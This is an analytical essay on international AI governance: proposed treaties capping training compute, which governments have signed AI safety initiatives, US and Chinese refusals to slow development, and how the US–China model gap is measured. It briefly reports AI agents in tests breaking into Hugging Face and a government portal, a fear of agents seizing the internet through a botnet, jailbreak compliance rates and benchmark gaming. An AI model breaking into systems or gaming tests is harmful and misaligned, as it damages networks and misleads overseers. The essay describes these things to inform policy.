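Under their draft, states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, because developers could otherwise make models more capable without larger training runs. The limit on training runs is low. DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds it, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and legislators have been considering thresholds of 10²⁶, a hundred times higher.

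A low ceiling greatly increases the number of states that matter. Suppose that each H100 averages 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half of what it could do at full speed. Then:

| Chips | Cost at 2025 prices | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,600 | $50 million | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 160,000 | $5 billion | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks |

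Almost any government, and many companies, could afford to break a ceiling of 10²⁴ in two weeks if they could buy the chips, but far fewer could afford to break one of 10²⁶ in that time. A lower ceiling therefore requires either more members or tighter control over who gets chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. In a separate explanation of the treaty, the MIRI team says it can work before every country has joined. The two positions are compatible because the treaty is meant to bind even states that have not agreed to it. Its members would deny outsiders chips and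 chipmaking equipment, and would act against any forbidden project they found.

One of the team's main worries is that researchers will move to a country outside the treaty. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful could help a project there disproportionately. Members might also cheat by running secret projects in such a country, and the suspicion that others were doing so could break up the agreement. Countries outside the treaty could keep improving algorithms and hardware until they needed far fewer chips, although the team thinks a country with little compute would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage. Companies in member states would lobby their governments to leave the treaty if foreign rivals undercut them.

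The treaty would require members to make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach, host or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to escape the ban would risk arrest. Inspectors would interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. Countries outside the coalition could gain access to its computing clusters by joining, while those that refused would face bans on their AI services. If they pursued superintelligence, they would also face sanctions, cyberattacks and finally the seizure or disabling of their hardware. A member that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters and would still face these measures afterwards.

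The controls on chips look more workable than those on people, because a researcher can carry an idea abroad in their head. The threat of arrest does little to deter someone who does not plan to return and whose new country refuses extradition.

Using force against a state that has broken no promise of its own raises a deeper difficulty. The MIRI team offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that pursue forbidden technology, but North Korea has nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. The world has survived that failure, whereas the team's premise is that a single superintelligence project anywhere could kill everyone. If that is right, the treaty would have to work much better than nuclear non-proliferation has.

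The draft nonetheless suggests an order of priority. The United States and China come first, followed by Taiwan, the Netherlands and the other states that supply or hold large numbers of chips. A country that has few chips and can't buy more could join later without much harm, unless researchers started moving there.

### Who has signed the broad initiatives

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups, including SaferAI, joined them. The signatories promised to create a common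 framework for evaluating advanced models, uphold principles of responsibility, and develop information sharing and early warning.

The list of signatories does not include the United States, China, Google or Meta. It also omits Britain and Japan, although their prime ministers took part in the launch meeting. Among the main chip-supply states, only the Netherlands signed. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, so the Call covers the developer and the main victim of the July break-in. By contrast, analysts criticise the US–China channel for leaving companies out. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

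An earlier text from Paris attracted far more support. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) listed 58 states as signatories of the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the February 2025 summit, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. China, South Korea and Japan signed. The United States and Britain refused, with Britain saying that the text did not go far enough on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI*. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 statement came out of a large summit and the Paris Call is still open to new signatories. The difference in support therefore may not show that governments sign general principles more readily than practical commitments.

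Two newer proposals would include more countries but have no signatories yet. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal suits China, but the Trump administration opposes global governance.

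A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU and South Korea, so it is a more promising setting for a testing agreement than the Paris Call, although Taiwan is not a member and the Netherlands is represented only through the EU.

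### Slower talks, more leaks and membership in tiers

A government that wants to avoid commitments can use a large negotiation to delay them. Guterres's one-year deadline is ambitious, given that two governments have not yet published a definition of an AI incident for their own channel. A year is also a long time at the current pace of AI development. If states insist on wide membership from the start, they could easily end up with no agreement while the risks grow.

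Adding members also increases the chance of a leak. If each government holding a secret warning had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of at least one leak among n governments would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 4 per cent for two governments, 33 per cent for 20, and 69 per cent for the 58 states that signed the 2025 statement. If a leaked warning described an unfixed software flaw, criminals could exploit the flaw.

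But China, the most sensitive recipient for American officials worried about losing commercial or military secrets, is already in the channel. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Adding Canada or the Netherlands would increase the risk of losing secrets far less than admitting China did. In a wider group, the leaks that matter most are those that reach criminals. Members can reduce these leaks by leaving unfixed flaws out of the warnings they share most widely.

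Membership could therefore have tiers. In a notification agreement, the United States and China could exchange sensitive details about an incident, give any state whose networks were hit what it needed to defend itself, and send everyone else a short alert. In July, a brief message that the attack had come from an OpenAI test would have resolved the most worrying question while revealing little about the unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena's proposal for sharing among close allies could provide a middle tier, with the EU and Britain contributing their own reports and test results.

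Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with separate tiers for states that make decisions and states that follow them. The coalition would grow as large as possible, but the United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, so fewer governments would have to approve each change. In an emergency, a technical body could also tighten the limits immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless the council objected.

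Tiers work well for states that mainly want to receive something, but states that must give something up are harder to persuade, because two rivals would be writing the rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may have to admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Dutch government, for example, could refuse a council's order to restrict ASML's exports if it had no seat on that council.

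## The view that the leading states should not bind themselves

The MIRI researchers' treaty would have to start with the United States and China, and both governments refuse to slow AI development. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would let nothing stifle the technology, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reported. He called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. Americans who share his position think a lead over China protects their country better than a treaty would. They expect common rules to hold back the more careful side and doubt that anyone can yet check compliance.

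### How a lead could protect a country

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the most detailed case for an American lead, although the company also supports talks with China on safety. One of its examples is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Selected partners got the model in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before the flaws were fixed. A lead therefore gives defenders time to repair their systems before an opponent has the same tool.

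Treasury Secretary Bessent similarly said on 20 November that American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers are already using, according to The Straits Times.

A lead could also allow a country to be more cautious. When a rival is close behind, companies have a reason to release models before testing them properly, and governments are less inclined to make them wait. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks with China would go best from that position. Trump has gone further and said that winning the competition would itself help deal with the risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

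Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, and other companies have also promoted this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign of newspaper advertisements and white papers, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who, in an essay opposing safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The argument could still be right, but it needs evidence from people with less to gain.

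### Why common rules could favour the less careful side

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, responded to Kimi K3 the day after Moonshot AI announced it. A Chinese model had topped a ranking for front-end coding for the first time, while Americans were banning new data centres and debating whether federal agencies should approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, adding that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. He wanted the government to address risks "in a targeted way", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In June he had estimated the American lead at only six to nine months and said that "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

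Sacks was talking about domestic rules, which China would not have to follow. A treaty would formally bind both countries, but it could still constrain the United States more. If an American company broke a limit, its employees, journalists or the courts might expose it. A Chinese company that broke the same limit with its government's approval would run less risk of exposure.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers take less care. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When the American government's testers at CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But these figures concern safeguards on public models. China could neglect those safeguards and still keep to a treaty that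 its government thought worthwhile.

The doubts about checking compliance are better founded. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, his model for a "speed limit" on self-improving AI is the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The article points out that satellites can count missiles but cannot show what a data centre is computing. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on what goes into training.

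Inspectors would have to find a secret project before it erased the US lead, though they would not have to catch every violation. If China needed six months to catch up, inspections that took a year to find a secret project would give the United States no protection. A small lead therefore requires much faster inspection than a large one.

### What the American government rejects and what it accepts

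Amodei published his proposal on 12 September 2026, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they agreed with his concerns. Trump responded the next day that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). He also said he did not want to work with President Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

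But in the same month his government agreed to the incident channel. Bessent has since talked about exchanging testing practices with China, and Trump's scheme for government access to unreleased models is voluntary. None of this obliges an American developer to train less capable models. Bessent likewise said that the understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". That understanding restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves companies free to improve the technology.

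The United States therefore rejects limits on development and any global body that could impose them. This does not rule out an agreement on notification or voluntary testing. Mandatory testing would meet resistance, since Sacks has said that an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could cause the United States to lose the AI race.

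People who want to rely on a lead also disagree about how to use it. In June the American government cut off foreign access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, according to The Next Web. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks warned late that month that restricting access to the most advanced American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning. Keeping a model at home guards against misuse, but selling it widely builds the market that pays for the next one.

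### Why China also refuses to slow down

Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal almost as quickly as Trump did. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The ministry holds that countries should work together on the risks without holding back technical progress, according to the news site Mixnews (2026), which cites NBC News.

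Chinese officials nonetheless talk about loss of control more readily than Trump does. On 15 September, Guo called for stronger safeguards to stop AI getting out of control and said no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* reported.

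China can call for control of AI and still refuse to slow its development because it treats domestic safety rules and foreign competition as separate matters. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* (2026) describes a government that regulates AI strictly at home but is unwilling to accept outside limits on development.

The follower also has its own reason to refuse a treaty. Suppose again that the leader's best model can handle 16-hour tasks and the follower's best can handle 4-hour ones. If both stopped today, the follower would stay behind for as long as the treaty lasted. If the treaty instead set a ceiling at 16 hours, the follower could catch up, and the leader would lose its advantage. According to Kommersant's *Трамп отверг замедление развития ИИ*, Americans may see limits as an obstacle to their leadership, while the Chinese may see them as an attempt to lock in the American advantage under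 the pretext of safety.

Amodei's plan gives China grounds for that suspicion. He wants to slow down while keeping the American lead, partly by denying China advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. China's state-backed Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Global Times also accused the plan's supporters of wanting to exclude China from global AI governance, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

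When Chinese leaders call for cooperation, they often mean wider access to AI. In July Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and urged others to use open-source models. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). Wider access would help China gain users and influence, and China would give up less than it would under a cap. A government could therefore support all of Xi's proposals and still oppose an agreement on limits.

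### How much safety a lead of a few months can buy

Most estimates of the American lead are well below the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. After Kimi K3 appeared, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. That estimate looks too low, since scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found leading Chinese open-weight models to be four to seven months behind the frontier.

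Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A six-month lead is too short for that, even if the United States uses all of it. It would have to lengthen its lead first or persuade China to slow down as well. mtslive's *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can build a frontier model. But if China needed only six months to reach today's American level, a pause longer than that would give up the lead.

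It is also unclear how a better model improves national security. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Chinese unease about Mythos suggests that a lead meant for defence can give a rival a reason to speed up.

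Bessent's claim has a similar weakness. He says attackers are using Chinese models now, while the United States is ahead, so the lead has not prevented the attacks. It may have reduced the damage, but only where defenders used the better models to repair their systems, as Firefox's developers did. A hospital that doesn't install the repairs gains little from the lead.

Kimi K3 is also weak evidence that rules are eroding America's lead. The gap narrowed while federal testing was voluntary, and Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, argues that China is catching up for reasons other than American regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If that is roughly right, the United States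 can adopt testing rules without losing its lead. The estimate does not apply to a cap on development, which could eliminate the lead if China ignored it.

### Accidents in the leading country

A lead over China does not prevent an accident at an American company. AI agents in American tests have already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Networks in every country would be at risk, including those in countries that had no say in how fast the company moved.

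Trump replies that people giving such warnings are "bringing up things that won't happen". Sacks takes the warnings more seriously but sees no need for a treaty. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and said they needed nobody's permission. He added that companies already have a strong motive for caution because they could face huge product-liability claims after a damaging cyberattack.

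Anthropic's conduct partly supports Sacks's view. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that in November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no law required it to. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American rivals as well as to China, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support to be legal. Liability also protects poorly against the worst accidents, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

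Others agree that governments cannot yet verify limits, and want to start developing ways to do so. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification methods. It notes that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes both improving verification technology and extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power. The United States could do this without promising to limit anything. It would be harder to persuade China to accept the longer lead, because China would be helping to design inspections while the United States tried to pull further ahead.

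### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one. But people who want the United States and China to sign first, people who want more signatories and people who oppose binding limits also disagree about facts:

- How long would China need to reach today's American level, and can the United States make that time longer? Relying on a lead makes much more sense if the answer is two years than if it is six months.
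- Do rules or chips decide who leads? Sacks stresses the cost of rules. If compute matters far more, the United States can accept testing without losing much.
- Would China slow down if the United States did? If ChinaTalk is right that it would, American restraint costs less than Trump and Sacks fear.
- Could a third country reach the frontier? Trump and Bessent treat China as the only rival that matters, and the case for starting with two signatories also relies on everyone else staying behind. Scher and colleagues think that another developer could catch up within a couple of years if only those two stopped.
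- Can inspectors find a secret project before it closes the gap? A limits agreement depends on this, while a notification agreement can work without inspections.
- How likely is a disaster at a leading company in the next year or two? If Amodei is right about the danger, waiting for a longer lead is itself a serious risk. If Trump is right, a cap would give up some of the benefits of AI to prevent something that was never going to happen.

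## Where frontier models are made and how far China trails

Estimates in 2026 of the American lead over China ranged from a few weeks to a year. There is less doubt about who makes the models. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. American developers produced 50 of them, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain produced one each. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and China's Alibaba 11.

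These counts make the frontier look more crowded than it is. The survey uses a list from Epoch AI that includes models that advanced the state of the art, but also models that are highly cited or historically significant. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a stricter measure. Epoch AI reports that thirteen models set a new record on it between September 2024 and June 2026, ten from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic.

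By late summer, the American lead over China came from only two companies. In the index's scores as of 1 September 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had models above Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot and Alibaba both scored slightly higher than xAI and Meta.

Other countries are much further behind. The French company Mistral released Medium 3.5 in April 2026, and it scored 142.5. American models had clearly passed that level 13 months earlier, and Chinese models nine months earlier. Britain's single notable model understates its role, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Epoch AI has listed the lab's models under both Britain and the United States. Apart from Britain, only the United States and China build frontier models for now.

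### What each estimate compares

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China differ mainly because they compare different things. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. AISI, its British counterpart, looked only at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

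| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Users' votes on models' answers | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Epoch AI | Combined scores on many benchmarks | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
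| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Best American and Chinese models on a weighted index | November 2026 | 65 points against 47 |

Stanford's figure is unlike the others. It comes from Arena, a site where users vote on which model gave the better answer and the votes are converted into chess-style ratings. In March the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference by the Chinese rating gives 2.7 per cent, but the zero on this kind of scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the votes unchanged but reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent.

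The difference in points is more informative. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player who is D points ahead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their games. A 39-point lead gives 56 per cent, so users would prefer the American model's answer only slightly more often than the Chinese model's.

Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between US and Chinese models has "effectively closed". That is true of user preferences on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. But if both models can handle a request easily, these votes reveal little about which could do something harder. Arena also put Mistral only 8 points behind DeepSeek, although Mistral's next model was far behind the Chinese frontier on Epoch AI's index. The Stanford survey cites research suggesting that developers can improve their Arena rankings by adapting models to the platform.

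Epoch AI and CAISI avoid some of these problems with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who take different tests. In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Epoch AI does something similar with whole benchmarks, and also estimates how sharply each one separates stronger models from weaker ones, as scaling01 explains. Epoch AI's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

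CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 on its own scale, where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

Epoch AI calculates the lag by taking the best Chinese score on each day and finding when the leading American model last scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of the current lag.

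### Why eight points can mean seven months or four

Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models shows how much the arithmetic matters. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this gap is a reasonable stand-in for the national one. Between January and May 2026, the best closed model was 8 points ahead on average, according to Epoch AI. The record on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. So:

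8 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.57 years, or about 7 months.

Yet Epoch AI gives the lag for those months as four months, because it matches release dates instead of dividing points by pace.

The two methods give different results for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026 and which scored 151.6. The highest score by a closed model was about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. A closed model had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's score five months before its release.

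Epoch AI's headline figure is more generous than that because it counts statistical ties as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and recalculates the scores, and it treats an open model as having matched an older record if the model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If Kimi K2.6 tied with Gemini 3 Pro under this rule, the lag would be measured from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro appeared, and would fall to just over four months. When Epoch AI requires a strictly higher score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

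The remaining difference arises because dividing points by pace depends on how far ahead the leader is now. On 20 April the record was 157.7, which was 6.1 points above Kimi K2.6, or about five months of progress at the average pace. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record to 159.4, and the same calculation gave almost seven months. The new record did not change the date when the frontier passed Kimi K2.6's score, which was in November. The two methods agree only if the leader improves steadily.

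The seven-month figure is therefore closer to the time the follower would need to catch up if it advanced at the frontier's average pace. The four-month figure measures the lag, with a generous allowance for ties.

A lag of a few months now means a large difference in ability. METR reported in November that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a seven-month lag means the leader can complete tasks 3.9 times as long as the follower can. The factor would be 2.2 for a four-month lag and 4.7 for an eight-month lag.

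This conversion assumes that China trails by as much on long software tasks as on Epoch AI's mix of benchmarks, but the gap on long tasks may be larger. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, was four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack.

### The rise and fall of Kimi K3

Before July, American officials and companies took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The performance of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, cast doubt on those estimates. It topped Arena's ranking for front-end coding and beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the site's general text ranking. It also cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8.

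Kimi K3 was also third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September it was ninth on Epoch AI's index, mostly because the two indexes rank models differently. On Epoch AI's September scores, Kimi K3 trailed seven models that were already out when it was released, so it would have started in eighth place. Only one new model, Claude Opus 5, overtook it in the following weeks.

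On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3. The same method gave only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. It is therefore a better guide to which models businesses will buy than to which country could build something dangerous first.

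The Epoch AI estimate has held up well. scaling01 used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, and Epoch AI later gave the model 157.3. The higher score still falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, so the estimated lag remains 4.4 to 5.3 months. But the score is uncertain. Kimi K3 would be about seven months behind at the bottom of the score's 90 per cent confidence interval and about three months behind at the top.

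A single release can also change the lag overnight. The table applies Epoch AI's method for measuring the national lag to its September scores.

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Score | When the American frontier passed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 11 December 2025 | 7.1 months |
| 16 July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
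| 1 September | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5 March 2026 | 5.9 months |

The lag fell by almost three months in a day, then grew by a month and a half without any Chinese developer slowing down, because it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Headlines will therefore tend to show a smaller gap just after a Chinese release than just before one.

Some reports in the autumn described a widening lag. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put open-weight models three to six months behind in September, and that Chinese models could now fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies resist distillation. The nine-month figure is a forecast that assumes those measures work. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.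 That is closer to a measurement, but Z.ai was not the leading Chinese developer, so China as a whole may have been less far behind.

Artificial Analysis's November scores put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, with models from OpenAI and Google in between. The gap looks worse for China than July's, but the two cannot be compared directly because the firm had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do less well, including one for how often a model makes things up. Converting the gap into a lag in months would require older models' scores under the new method.

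American companies released much stronger models in the autumn, so the gap has probably widened since July. The next major Chinese release will make it clearer how much of this change is lasting.

Comparisons over time by the same organisations show no clear long-term trend that a treaty could be based on. AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the overall lag at about six months for GLM-5.2, which came out in June, down from eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models rose slightly, from three months in an earlier analysis to four in the first half of 2026.

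### Tests that developers choose and train for

DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro suggested it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests suggested a gap of eight months. Both sets of results can be accurate, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish.

On one mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent, so the test was too easy to show much difference between them. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so developers can't train their models on its questions. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

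Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. Epoch AI separately ran Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

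Companies outside China also tune their models to popular benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls the practice standard across much of the industry and says many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Meta faced criticism in 2025 for using special variants of Llama 4 to improve its ranking, according to Stanford HAI. Interconnects thinks that GLM-5.3's published scores are genuine but that the model is probably narrower than the best American ones.

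Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. If so, most published estimates make China look closer than it is. If developers in both countries tuned their models equally, the scores would be too high but the gap might be about right. The safest evidence comes from tests that developers have never seen, and government testers are among the few who run them on both countries' models.

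### A larger gap in hacking

Kimi K3's performance varied greatly by skill. It was better than every American model at making web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which helps researchers test new ideas faster. It was far behind in cybersecurity, the skill that matters most for the incidents governments have discussed.

The lag of four to seven months that AISI reported applies only to hacking, although news reports have presented it as a general measure. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. But on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, so the model's lag in hacking was shorter than the six months CAISI found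 overall.

But Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April, with some of the largest improvements in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 at 41 per cent and Mythos Preview at 57 per cent. A model only four months behind can therefore score less than half as high as the best one.

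This kind of lag is also a poor predictor of how long catching up will take. China had nearly reached the level the United States was at before the advance, and AISI says its results cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat that advance.

Kimi K3 came out about three months after those two models and did not match them. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never took full control of the target, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

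Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help once it had been given initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would usually be harder. But this Chinese model could do this despite trailing badly in the rankings, so an agreement to warn of such attacks would have needed to include China in July, regardless of the size of the American lead in hacking.

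### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons depend mainly on models that outsiders can use. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap because leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons.

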